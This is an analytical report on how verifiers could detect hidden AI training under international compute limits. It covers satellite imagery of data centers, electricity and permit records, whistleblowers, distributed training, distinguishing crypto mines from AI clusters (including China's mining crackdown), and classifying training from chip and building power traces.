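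Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that about 500 data centers worldwide were larger than 10 megawatts, with a 70% confidence interval of 335 to 1,325. Their count probably missed some Chinese and private corporate sites, and most of the 500 were not AI data centers. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Data centers* listed 99 large AI sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone), an average of about 160 megawatts each. This list leaves out ordinary data centers and most small AI sites, so it doesn't replace the 2023 count.

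Better chips make the 10-megawatt mark less useful each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computation per watt improves about 1.6-fold annually. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, one site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts of IT power, and should reach 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. That would raise its computing power per megawatt from about 840 H100-equivalents to about 2,290 in two years. At that efficiency, a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 8,000 H100-equivalents, would need 3.5 megawatts of IT power. With cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts at around 30%, a site running it would draw about 4.5 megawatts.

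Algorithms improve as well. If the FLOP needed for a given result also falls by a factor of 3 each year, the power needed to get that result in a fixed time falls by a factor of almost 5 each year. A result that takes 100 megawatts today would take about 4 megawatts two years later.

### What satellite images show

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, has built a public database of AI data centers largely from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free, low-resolution images can show when a builder clears the land, but counting the fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

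Epoch can estimate how much power a site uses by looking at its cooling fans. One building at the Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Epoch's model estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Additional analysis suggests that estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch has published its method but not the details of how to analyze the images, which a treaty body would have to work out for itself.

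Measuring a known site is much easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or an existing database. For instance, the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Epoch's researchers then searched satellite images of one county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Occasionally they find sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for one of Meta's. A verifier searching a large country for a secret site might not know which county to search or have a similar building for comparison.

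Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This is not a detection rate, because the database favors large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. A verifier with more staff could probably cover more, but few of the owners were trying to hide their sites. Epoch also warns that the database lacks many sites below 100 megawatts, and that some larger sites have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard design is an example, and a single Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

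The best public evidence on small sites comes from Joshua Clymer, who built an image classifier in 2025 to recognize data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable, since a classifier that detects half of small data centers would still miss all four one time in 16. But the result fits what is known about cooling equipment.

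Large arrays of cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have even one cooling tower, so an array beside a 2,000-square-meter building would look odd. The power and computation figures in the table assume H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each and 40% utilization.

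| H100s at the site | Power | FLOP in one year | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | Large cooling plant, usually with generators and a substation |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Ordinary air-conditioning units on something the size of a shipping container |

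If California's threshold were a ban, the smallest site that could break it would be about as small as satellites can reliably find, but the smallest site that could break MIRI's ban would have no distinctive appearance.

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and can take them from the side. They help identify the equipment on a suspicious building, but a small data center still looks ordinary up close. They also need permission to fly over the country, and the government most likely to be hiding a large site can refuse it.

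Infrared images can help show whether a site is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, released an image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters per pixel. SatVu said the heat revealed activity in the cooling systems and substations. A verifier could use such images to check an operator's claim that a site was switched off, but they would not show what the computers were doing, such as whether they were training AI or mining bitcoin.

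An undeclared cluster could also be inside a data center the verifier already knows about. Baker mentions secret rooms, areas that supposedly contain no chips, and ordinary server rooms with more chips than the operator reported. Satellites could help only by revealing undeclared construction. To find anything else, inspectors would have to compare the building with its declared design, look for chips, and put cameras in areas that should stay empty. This worry is realistic, since part of Iraq's nuclear program was next door to facilities that inspectors visited.

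### Electricity records and equipment orders

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than at night. A data center's demand is high and nearly constant, so a utility could search its records for that pattern. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines show it too, but the list of such sites drawing 10 megawatts would still be short enough for investigators to check. A site of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart consider that too little for power use to be useful in finding secret sites. A 100-kilowatt site would be one of millions of commercial customers of similar size in the United States alone.

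Power records are useful mainly because their errors differ from those of satellite images. A building with ordinary cooling may have a suspicious electricity bill, and vice versa. Suppose each method wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, independently of the other. In a country with a million candidate buildings, each method would produce about 10,000 false alarms, but only about 100 ordinary buildings would be flagged by both. However, investigating only the buildings flagged by both would miss more hidden data centers. If each method alone finds 80% of them, again independently, only 64% will appear on both lists.

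Foreign verifiers cannot count on getting the utility's records, because the utility is subject to the government they are checking. Those records also leave out electricity generated on site. On-site generation is becoming more common at lawful data centers, so it is weak evidence of a secret one. Suitable power sources are not scarce either. Scher and Thiergart observe that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output in the tens or low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts for training at several sites, though not easily.

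Building a data center also involves buying transformers, chillers and generators, and usually applying for permits. In the United States, permits have been very useful to Epoch. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an operator normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although this is becoming less true of the largest AI sites. Some applications also include blueprints, an address and the owner's name.

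Equipment orders should work similarly. A large transformer and an array of cooling towers would be a strange purchase for a building of 2,000 square meters, and the order might become known before construction was finished. But an order for 1 megawatt of air-cooled chillers could be for a hotel. Access to the records also depends on where the supplier is. A foreign supplier's government might share them, but a state that buys from its own factories can keep them secret. Orders are therefore most useful for checking a site that other evidence has already made suspicious.

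Sensors close to a building can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions. They are among the few ways to investigate an underground site, but somebody has to know where to put them. The heavy exchange of data that distinguishes training takes place inside the cluster, so an eavesdropper monitoring network traffic from outside would see only modest, irregular activity.

### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

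People can reveal a secret site that looks ordinary from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale computing. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement. That ranking seems right for small sites, but for a 100-megawatt site a satellite image is much firmer evidence than one person's account.

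A whistleblower can tell the verifier what a site is for, which images can't show. Whistleblower programs also need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so fewer could report a violation. The government hiding the site can also punish anyone who talks, so the promise of a reward or a safe place to live abroad would have to be credible.

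Inspectors can interview several employees about the same work and look for contradictions in their accounts. However, inspectors can only interview people they know about, and some people lie well. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

A secret project to train an advanced model would also need skilled researchers, who might leave known laboratories or stop appearing in public. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include monitoring where researchers work, and both come from MIRI. Scher and Thiergart think such monitoring could be promising but acknowledge that it raises concerns about privacy and sovereignty. It would probably also produce many false alarms in the first months of an agreement, because a ban on large training runs would make many researchers change jobs. And a researcher's disappearance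 wouldn't reveal where the data center is, since the people who write the software don't have to work near the chips.

Intelligence agencies can combine all of this with informants and intercepted messages, and they don't need the other government's consent. Nuclear inspectors have long depended on them for tips about undeclared sites. But an agency may be unwilling to show other countries its evidence because that could expose a source, and those countries may not take its word. Outsiders also can't tell from public research how good the agencies are. The 10-megawatt mark reflects what outsiders can do with commercial images, and a major power may be able to do better.

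### Training spread over many sites

A large training run no longer strictly needs a single large building, so a search for such buildings could miss it. In distributed training, each site typically works on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to keep training a single model. Google trained its first Gemini models this way across several data centers, using its own fast network. Researchers have since found methods that need much less communication between sites, but have mostly demonstrated them at smaller scales.

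Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000. Together the chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilization, or about 38 days if splitting them up made the run take 30% longer. Each site would draw 6 megawatts, compared with 130 for a single site holding all the chips. Scher and Thiergart think a state with the chips could probably hide each site, so they argue that verifiers should rely more on tracking chips than on finding data centers.

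Dividing the work among more sites increases the risk that some of it will be discovered. If each of 20 sites has a 10% chance of discovery, independently of the others, the verifier has an 88% chance of finding at least one. More sites also mean more purchases and more people who know about the work. But discovering one site does not reveal the other 19, and if the limit applies only to the total computation, 5,000 chips in one place may not break any rule. Finding the site would be more useful under an agreement that required operators to declare every cluster of that size, because failing to declare it would itself be a violation.

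MIRI's draft agreement has such a rule, with a threshold of 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) examined whether training could be spread over clusters too small for the rule to cover. It reviewed the published experiments, built a simulator to extrapolate from them to much larger networks, and concluded that the first version of the rule left a gap because it counted only computing power. The revised version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and requires five times as many clusters, because each can contain fewer chips.

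Such a network would have tens of thousands of clusters, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would report the network. The verifier would also have located most of the existing chips when the agreement began, and a surprise inspection of one cluster might turn up evidence of the others. MIRI concludes that the operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

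The argument about technicians is persuasive for a network of that size. The cost figures are less certain, because they come from a simulation of training at scales nobody has attempted, and MIRI was testing its own proposal. The conclusion is also about frontier-scale models, and a smaller run that still exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP would take far fewer clusters and technicians. All of this depends on the strict rule that MIRI wants. If operators had to declare only clusters above 5,000 chips, a secret network could have 20 sites instead of tens of thousands.

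### How likely a hidden project is to be found

Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to set a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, so this ceiling is much too high to be reassuring. But that many chips would draw 1.3 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

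The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before a deal with the United States, according to a comment under its *Additional research for Plan A*. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and carries out the diversion competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of the violation. It does not account for the chance that someone discovers China's project later.

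That median is for a future with many more chips than today. If 1.5 million were 1.4% of the total, the world would have more than 100 million H100-equivalents. The same percentages of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000. If they were all H100s, the smaller number could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months and the larger in ten days, so even the smaller number would be enough to violate a 10²⁶ FLOP ban. The project's members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing, and still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

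The estimate covers how much a state could divert without being caught while doing it, not how soon someone would find the chips afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for that either, because it depends on what intelligence agencies can do, which is hard to judge from public information. The chance that someone reports a site depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, a rate made up for illustration, and 1,000 people know, the chance of at least one report is 63% within a year but only 22% within three months. If 50 people know, it is about 5% within a year. The real chances may be higher or lower, and they are not independent, since one arrest could scare everyone into silence. But a short run at a small site would probably be over before a whistleblower came forward.

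## Telling an AI cluster from a cryptocurrency mine

A search for hidden training sites will also find other buildings that draw a lot of power day and night, and many of them will be cryptocurrency mines. *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites a government count of 137 mines in the United States in 2023. The 101 mines with known power use could draw a total of 10.3 gigawatts, an average of about 100 megawatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten note that single mines reach 500 megawatts.

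A verifier could not check a suspicious building against a list of lawful mines, because even the US government has no complete list. In *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the U.S. Energy Information Administration had both the location and the capacity of only 52 mines, and could narrow mining's share of the country's electricity use only to between 0.6% and 2.3%. The agency began an emergency survey of miners but withdrew it in March 2024 after a legal dispute with mining companies.

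### What a mine computes

Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks, and miners compete to add the next one. A miner combines recent transactions with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any data into a string of characters nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The miner wins if the string begins with enough zeros, and otherwise changes the number and tries again. The network adjusts the difficulty so that somebody wins about every ten minutes. The winner gets 3.125 bitcoins, worth about $220,000 in March 2026, plus fees. Miners worldwide were making roughly 10²¹ attempts per second at that time.

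Miners look for cheap electricity, for instance near hydroelectric dams or gas wells with no pipeline, and they run their machines most of the time. AI companies also need a lot of power, and cheap land close to the supply. From a distance, both kinds of site are big, plain buildings beside a substation, with a steady load and a lot of waste heat.

A cryptocurrency mine and an AI cluster do different kinds of computing. Hashing doesn't use decimal numbers, so a mine that only hashes performs no FLOP, however much electricity it uses. The first miners used ordinary computers and then graphics processors, the family of chips that includes the H100. Since 2013, Bitcoin miners have switched to chips that can compute only one hash function and therefore cannot train or run a model. Scher and Thiergart propose that verifiers start by excluding any hardware that could not support a large training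 run, and Bitcoin mining chips are about the clearest example.

Miners of some other currencies kept using graphics processors. The most important of these currencies was Ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, whose network stopped using the hashing race in September 2022. Some Ether miners reportedly quit and others moved to smaller currencies. An operator who claims to be mining with a building full of graphics processors is therefore less believable today than in 2021.

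### Which differences show from outside

| Feature | Typical Bitcoin mine | Typical AI cluster | Where a verifier can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Single-purpose mining chips | Graphics processors or other AI chips | Inside the building |
| Links between machines | Slow, because each machine works alone | Very fast, because the chips work together | Inside the building |
| Cooling | Often just fans that blow outside air past the machines | Chillers or cooling towers | Partly in satellite images |
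| Backup power | Little or none | Usually rows of generators | Satellite images and permits |
| When electricity is expensive | Shuts down | Usually keeps running | The utility's records |

Cooling and backup generators are useful clues when nobody is hiding anything. A miner can do without generators because it loses only some income in an outage, while an AI company may need them to keep its models running for customers. But someone training a model in secret could also do without generators by saving the partly trained model often and restarting after an outage. Cooling is becoming a less useful clue because some newer mining machines use water.

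Shutdowns when electricity is expensive may be the most informative difference a verifier can check without a visit. The Antminer S19 XP Hyd, a mining machine, makes 255 trillion attempts per second and draws 5.3 kilowatts. With miners worldwide making 10²¹ attempts per second, it would have earned about $8 a day at the March 2026 bitcoin price, leaving out fees. That is about 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, so its owner should switch it off when electricity costs more than that. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.3 kilowatts earns about $1.54 per kilowatt-hour, so its owner has a reason to keep it running at all but the most extreme electricity prices.

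Miners in Texas have further reasons to shut down. According to the Congressional Research Service, they can resell electricity at higher prices during shortages, and some receive payments for offering to cut their use. The power records of a real Texas mine should therefore show sudden drops when demand peaks. A supposed mine that never shuts down is worth inspecting, although it may pay a fixed price for power or have its own gas supply.

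The reverse inference, that a site which shuts down is a mine, is weaker because an AI developer can fake shutdowns with little delay to training. Pausing a training run for 5% of the time makes it finish only about 5% later. Some other large electricity users can also join the Texas scheme, so an AI company might have lawful reasons to shut down in the same pattern.

A verifier can also check what a mine produces. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can confirm mining results quickly and with near certainty, without repeating the work. A 100-megawatt mine could run about 19,000 of the Antminer machines, which would do about 0.5% of the world's mining and win about 21 blocks in an average month. Most miners share their winnings through mining pools, which also count each member's near misses, so the pool's records would measure a mine's hashing much more precisely than its block count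 would.

This check has two gaps. The results don't show where the hashing took place, so an operator could submit results from another mine. They also don't show how efficient the machines were. The older Antminer S9 uses almost five times as much electricity per attempt as the newer machines. An operator could claim to run 100 megawatts of S9s, produce the same results with 21 megawatts of the newer machines, and use the other 79 for about 60,000 H100s. Those could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks at 40% utilization. The claim would look odd, since an S9 earned only about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in March 2026, but only a visit would disprove it.

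During a visit, an inspector can open a random sample of machines and ask the operator to run them, which should quickly show whether the main halls contain mining chips. The inspector also has to check every other room, because a small AI cluster would not show up in the electricity readings or the mining results. Within a year, 80 H100s could break MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP while drawing about a thousandth of the power of a 100-megawatt mine. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would take about 8,000 H100s, which would use a tenth of the site's power.

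### How China searched for forbidden mines

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is a case of a government searching for computing it had forbidden. In April 2021, China hosted almost half of the world's Bitcoin mining, and the authorities began closing mines that spring. In September, the country's economic planning agency, its central bank and nine other authorities issued a joint notice against mining, summarized in China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that the notice strictly prohibited new mines and that local governments' energy-saving records would partly depend on stopping them.

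The closures cut the world's total mining speed to 57 × 10¹⁸ attempts per second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December, it had recovered to 194 × 10¹⁸, close to its level before the ban. Analysts can estimate this total from the public record of blocks, so they could tell that a great many machines had stopped. A verifier of a training limit would have no comparable figure for total AI training.

It is harder to say how much mining continued in China. In location data from four mining pools, used in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the country's share of global mining fell to almost zero in July and August 2021. It jumped to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022, second only to the United States. The Centre concluded that miners were operating covertly, mainly by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites.

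They also doubted the timing, since nobody could find or build so many hidden sites in a month. More likely, many Chinese miners never stopped. They may have sent their traffic through foreign servers at the height of the crackdown and returned to Chinese ones when they felt safer. Slow connections reduce miners' income, so miners have reason to prefer nearby servers. The same data showed 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mines. So the figure of zero was probably wrong, and the 21% is only a rough estimate.

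More recent figures also conflict. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported an estimate by Luxor, a company that serves miners, that China had about 14% of the network in late 2025. In a 2024 survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, China was not among the top five countries, even though the fifth had only 2.6%. But the survey covered about half of the network, and illegal miners have little reason to answer surveys. If Luxor is right and Chinese miners have machines as efficient as the newer Antminer, they were using roughly 3 gigawatts four years after China banned mining. Some local officials may have tolerated them, so this figure does not measure how much the authorities failed to find.

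Chinese authorities found many cryptocurrency mines through their internet traffic. Miners usually stay connected to a pool, so investigators could look for connections to known pools, trace them to internet addresses, and find the matching electricity accounts, as Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) describes. In Jiangsu province, the telecommunications regulator found 4,502 addresses this way, about a fifth of them at public institutions.

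Together these miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of about 11 megawatts, or 2.4 kilowatts per address. This was only 0.01% of the province's electricity demand. Shine's *China cracking down on cryptocurrency 'mining'* reports that the authorities also planned to analyze unusual electricity use, but loads this small would be hard to find from power records alone. Network traffic was also light. The news site Forkast reported that the whole province sent about 137 megabits per second to mining pools, which a good home internet connection could carry.

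Figures from the neighboring province of Zhejiang show how often the suspicions were correct. Investigators there screened nearly 4,700 suspect addresses and linked 184 of them to 77 public bodies, according to The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021). Inspectors then visited and confirmed mining at 119 of the addresses but at only 20 of the public bodies, Forkast reported.

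Even a confirmed case did not always mean the owner was guilty. Forkast later reported that 34 state-owned bodies in Zhejiang had mined deliberately, while 32 had computers infected with software that mined for somebody else. Peking University (2021) told its departments that most of the mining on its machines came from infections. The traffic correctly revealed mining in these cases, but inspectors still had to find out who was responsible.

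Mines could also pass as data centers. Jiangsu's regulator took action against miners who presented their operations as data centers. In 2022, Shanghai told data center companies to check their own sites and customers and to sign a pledge not to mine. Companies that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and damage to their official credit records, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022).

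Finding miners was in several ways easier for China than finding training runs would be for a foreign verifier. China could use the records of its own utilities and internet providers and send inspectors wherever it liked. Miners also had to keep contacting the outside world to get paid, whereas a secret cluster at a single site can train a model without sending anything out. But miners could split up their operations almost without limit, which made them harder to find, because a mining machine earns as much in a cupboard as in a warehouse. A large training run would be much harder to scatter in 2.4-kilowatt pieces.

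### Mines that become AI data centers

A site that a verifier has correctly identified as a mine can later switch to AI. Ansari (2026), writing for S&P Global in February, named six listed mining companies that were gradually moving capacity to AI and similar computing: IREN, Riot Platforms, Core Scientific, HIVE, Cipher and TeraWulf. A likely reason, based on the earnings figures above, is that an H100 brings in about 24 times as much per kilowatt-hour as a mining machine, although it costs far more to buy.

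By May 2026 some bitcoin mining companies were well advanced in switching from mining to AI, according to TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026). Core Scientific expected to have only one or two sites still mining by the end of the year, as it made room for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In the first quarter, it wrote down the value of its mining equipment and buildings by $266.5 million. Cipher had stopped mining at its Black Pearl site and put $30.8 million worth of machines up for sale.

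TeraWulf owned about 54,100 mining machines at the end of March, but only about 35,500 were running. If the idle ones each drew 3.3 to 5.3 kilowatts, like the newer models that the Congressional Research Service describes, they would have used about 60 to 100 megawatts. The same power could supply between 47,000 and 76,000 H100s. This gives an idea of how much computing one company's grid connections could support, but it doesn't show that TeraWulf had already switched the power to AI, since a company may keep old machines in storage.

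All of these companies announced what they were doing, but a secret conversion would be useful to a developer because the power supply would already have an innocent explanation. By December 2025, mining companies in Texas had asked to connect about 20 gigawatts of new demand, or 9% of all large requests. Developers will probably never build much of this, but any site connected for mining could later hold AI chips without a new power line.

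Converting a mine into an AI data center would usually require changes to the building. Fortune (2025) reported an analyst's view that companies such as Google and Amazon may doubt that miners can convert their simpler facilities. New chillers and generators would show up in satellite images, so a verifier should keep watching known mines, particularly after they change owners. Converting a small part of a mine would be much harder to notice, so an inspection that finds only mining chips is weak evidence about what the site contains six months later.

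### Other computing on the same chips

Scientific computing is harder to rule out during a visit, because supercomputers that simulate the climate or nuclear weapons often use the same kinds of chips as AI clusters, with equally fast links between computers. Rendering, which produces images for films and games, also uses graphics processors, but each computer can work on its own frame, so a rendering site doesn't need such fast links. Slow links in a building full of graphics processors are some evidence against a large training run there, but the building could still be contributing to a run spread over several sites.

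Measurements of the chips themselves can help with these cases. Using such measurements, Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) and Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) could usually tell AI training from other computing.

Inference is a more serious problem than mining because it is so common and runs on the same chips as training. A verifier who suspects that a mine is really an AI cluster can find out with a thorough visit. But an inspector looking at 10,000 H100s cannot see whether they are answering users' questions or training a new model, and the operator can switch between the two as soon as the inspector leaves.

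## Telling training from other work by its power draw

Unlike an inspector, a power meter can stay in the building permanently. The pattern of a chip's power draw depends on what it computes, so a power trace may reveal training without giving the verifier access to the model or to customers' data. Several researchers who tested this in 2026 recognized undisguised training very well and disguised training fairly well, but none of them used an outside meter on a real training cluster.

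### Why training has a beat

In a large training run, the chips work in sync. Each processes its share of the data at high power, then they exchange results and power falls until the next step begins. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which this cycle lasts about one second. Computing takes 55% to 80% of the cycle, and power drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. Because the chips do this together, the drops add up. At a site with 10,000 H100s drawing 13 megawatts, the load would swing by a few megawatts about once a second.

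Inference lacks the regular power pattern that chips share during training. Users send requests at irregular times, and the software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. The chips also alternate between reading prompts and generating tokens, and generating tokens needs much less arithmetic. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li et al., 2026), a review for power engineers, includes traces in which training power drops repeatedly and inference power comes in irregular bursts.

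One second is only a typical value. The same review reports power swings of 20 to 40 cycles per second from communication between chips, which are too fast for a slow meter to record. The two figures may describe different things, since chips can exchange data many times within one training step. Steps may also take longer in very large runs. If 16,384 H100s at 40% utilization trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 16 million tokens per step, each step would take about six seconds.

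A probe close to a single chip can pick up finer differences. Each training step ends with a parameter update, which inference lacks. The update mostly moves data, so the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip made training especially easy to recognize. Rahman and Tajdari point to a more basic constraint, which is that training does three times as much arithmetic per token as inference and so uses roughly three times the energy. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period but can reduce the total only by training less.

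### Where the verifier can measure

The four main studies took measurements at different distances from the chip. The latest, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), used a probe clamped around a chip's power cable, as Gargiulo and Kulp had done.

| Study | Instrument | Readings per second | Data | Who controls the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own sensors | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | Operator |
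| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 10 million | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised traces of five seconds | Verifier |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200 | 200,000 | 23.4 hours of current from 62 runs | Verifier |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter on a building's supply | 20 in the main tests | 200 five-minute traces of each kind | Verifier |

The most convenient way to measure a chip's power draw is with its own sensors. Nvidia's chips report their power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, and reading these figures once a second adds almost no overhead. But an operator who controls the software can send false or old readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that a verifier would need tamper-resistant sensor readings, a signed connection and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Those protections matter less when a cloud provider checks its customers, because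 the provider controls the machine.

A clamp-on probe avoids this problem because its readings never pass through the operator's software. But each probe in these experiments covered only one chip, so a site with 10,000 chips might need 10,000 probes. Probing a random sample of chips would be cheaper, but it would help only if the operator could not tell which chips had probes.

Fast probes also raise a privacy concern. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and even users' text. A slow meter on the building's power supply should reveal much less.

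### Recognizing training on individual chips

Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to the measurements. It classified 98.2% of 30-second recordings correctly, detecting 98.9% of the training with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. If each recording were judged separately, a chip doing only lawful work would set off an alarm about every 16 minutes. A verifier could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

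The classifier was more than 99% accurate on each of the nine chip models when that model was left out of its training data. This transfer to new hardware is encouraging because a treaty would have to cover many kinds of chip.

The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. They tested 20 families of disguise, each with a classifier trained only on the other 19. Average accuracy was 92.2%. In the hardest cases, where the opponent had studied an earlier version of the classifier, the detection rate was between 43% and 87%. Once the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

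Training on several chips at once was harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even when it was disguised in a way the classifier had not seen before, apparently because the traffic between chips provided more information. This result matters more than the weak results on single chips because a large run needs many chips, but the biggest machines in the study had only eight.

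Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reached 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Their data covered 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256. A verifier could therefore use a much slower and probably cheaper instrument.

They also tried four ways of disguising training. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the parameter update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so at the upper end a run would take more than three times as long.

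These results may not carry over to other settings. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference traces covered only the reading of prompts, although a chatbot spends much of its time generating tokens. Kimpson later applied their published classifiers to his own recordings. The version that had learned from disguised examples labeled all of the lawful prompt reading as training. The version without those examples wrongly flagged only 2.4% of it, but missed one hidden training run completely. The two experiments used different workloads and recording equipment, so they don't fairly rank the methods, but they do show that a classifier can raise false alarms or miss training when used outside the laboratory where it was built.

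### Following the beat through a building's meter

A meter on the building's power supply needs no access to individual servers, and the verifier can protect it against tampering. But it measures the combined draw of everything in the building, and although a training run's power draw rises and falls with each step, the frequency of that pattern changes during a real run. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or congested cable can slow the run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a strong signal at one fixed frequency will therefore miss the pattern.

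Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research, called a Viterbi line tracker. It looks for a beat that changes frequency slowly:

1. The software divides a five-minute power trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It divides each value by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A frequency of ordinary strength scores 0, and one that is 20 times stronger scores about 3.
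4. It chooses one frequency in each frame. The choices form a path through the trace, which gains the score at every frequency it passes through and loses one point for every step to a neighboring frequency.
5. It finds the path with the highest total and compares the average score per frame with an alarm level.

In symbols, if *L* is the score from the third step, *k* is the position of the chosen frequency among the 23 in frame *j*, and *N* is the number of frames, the result is

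*V* = (1/*N*) × max [Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|].

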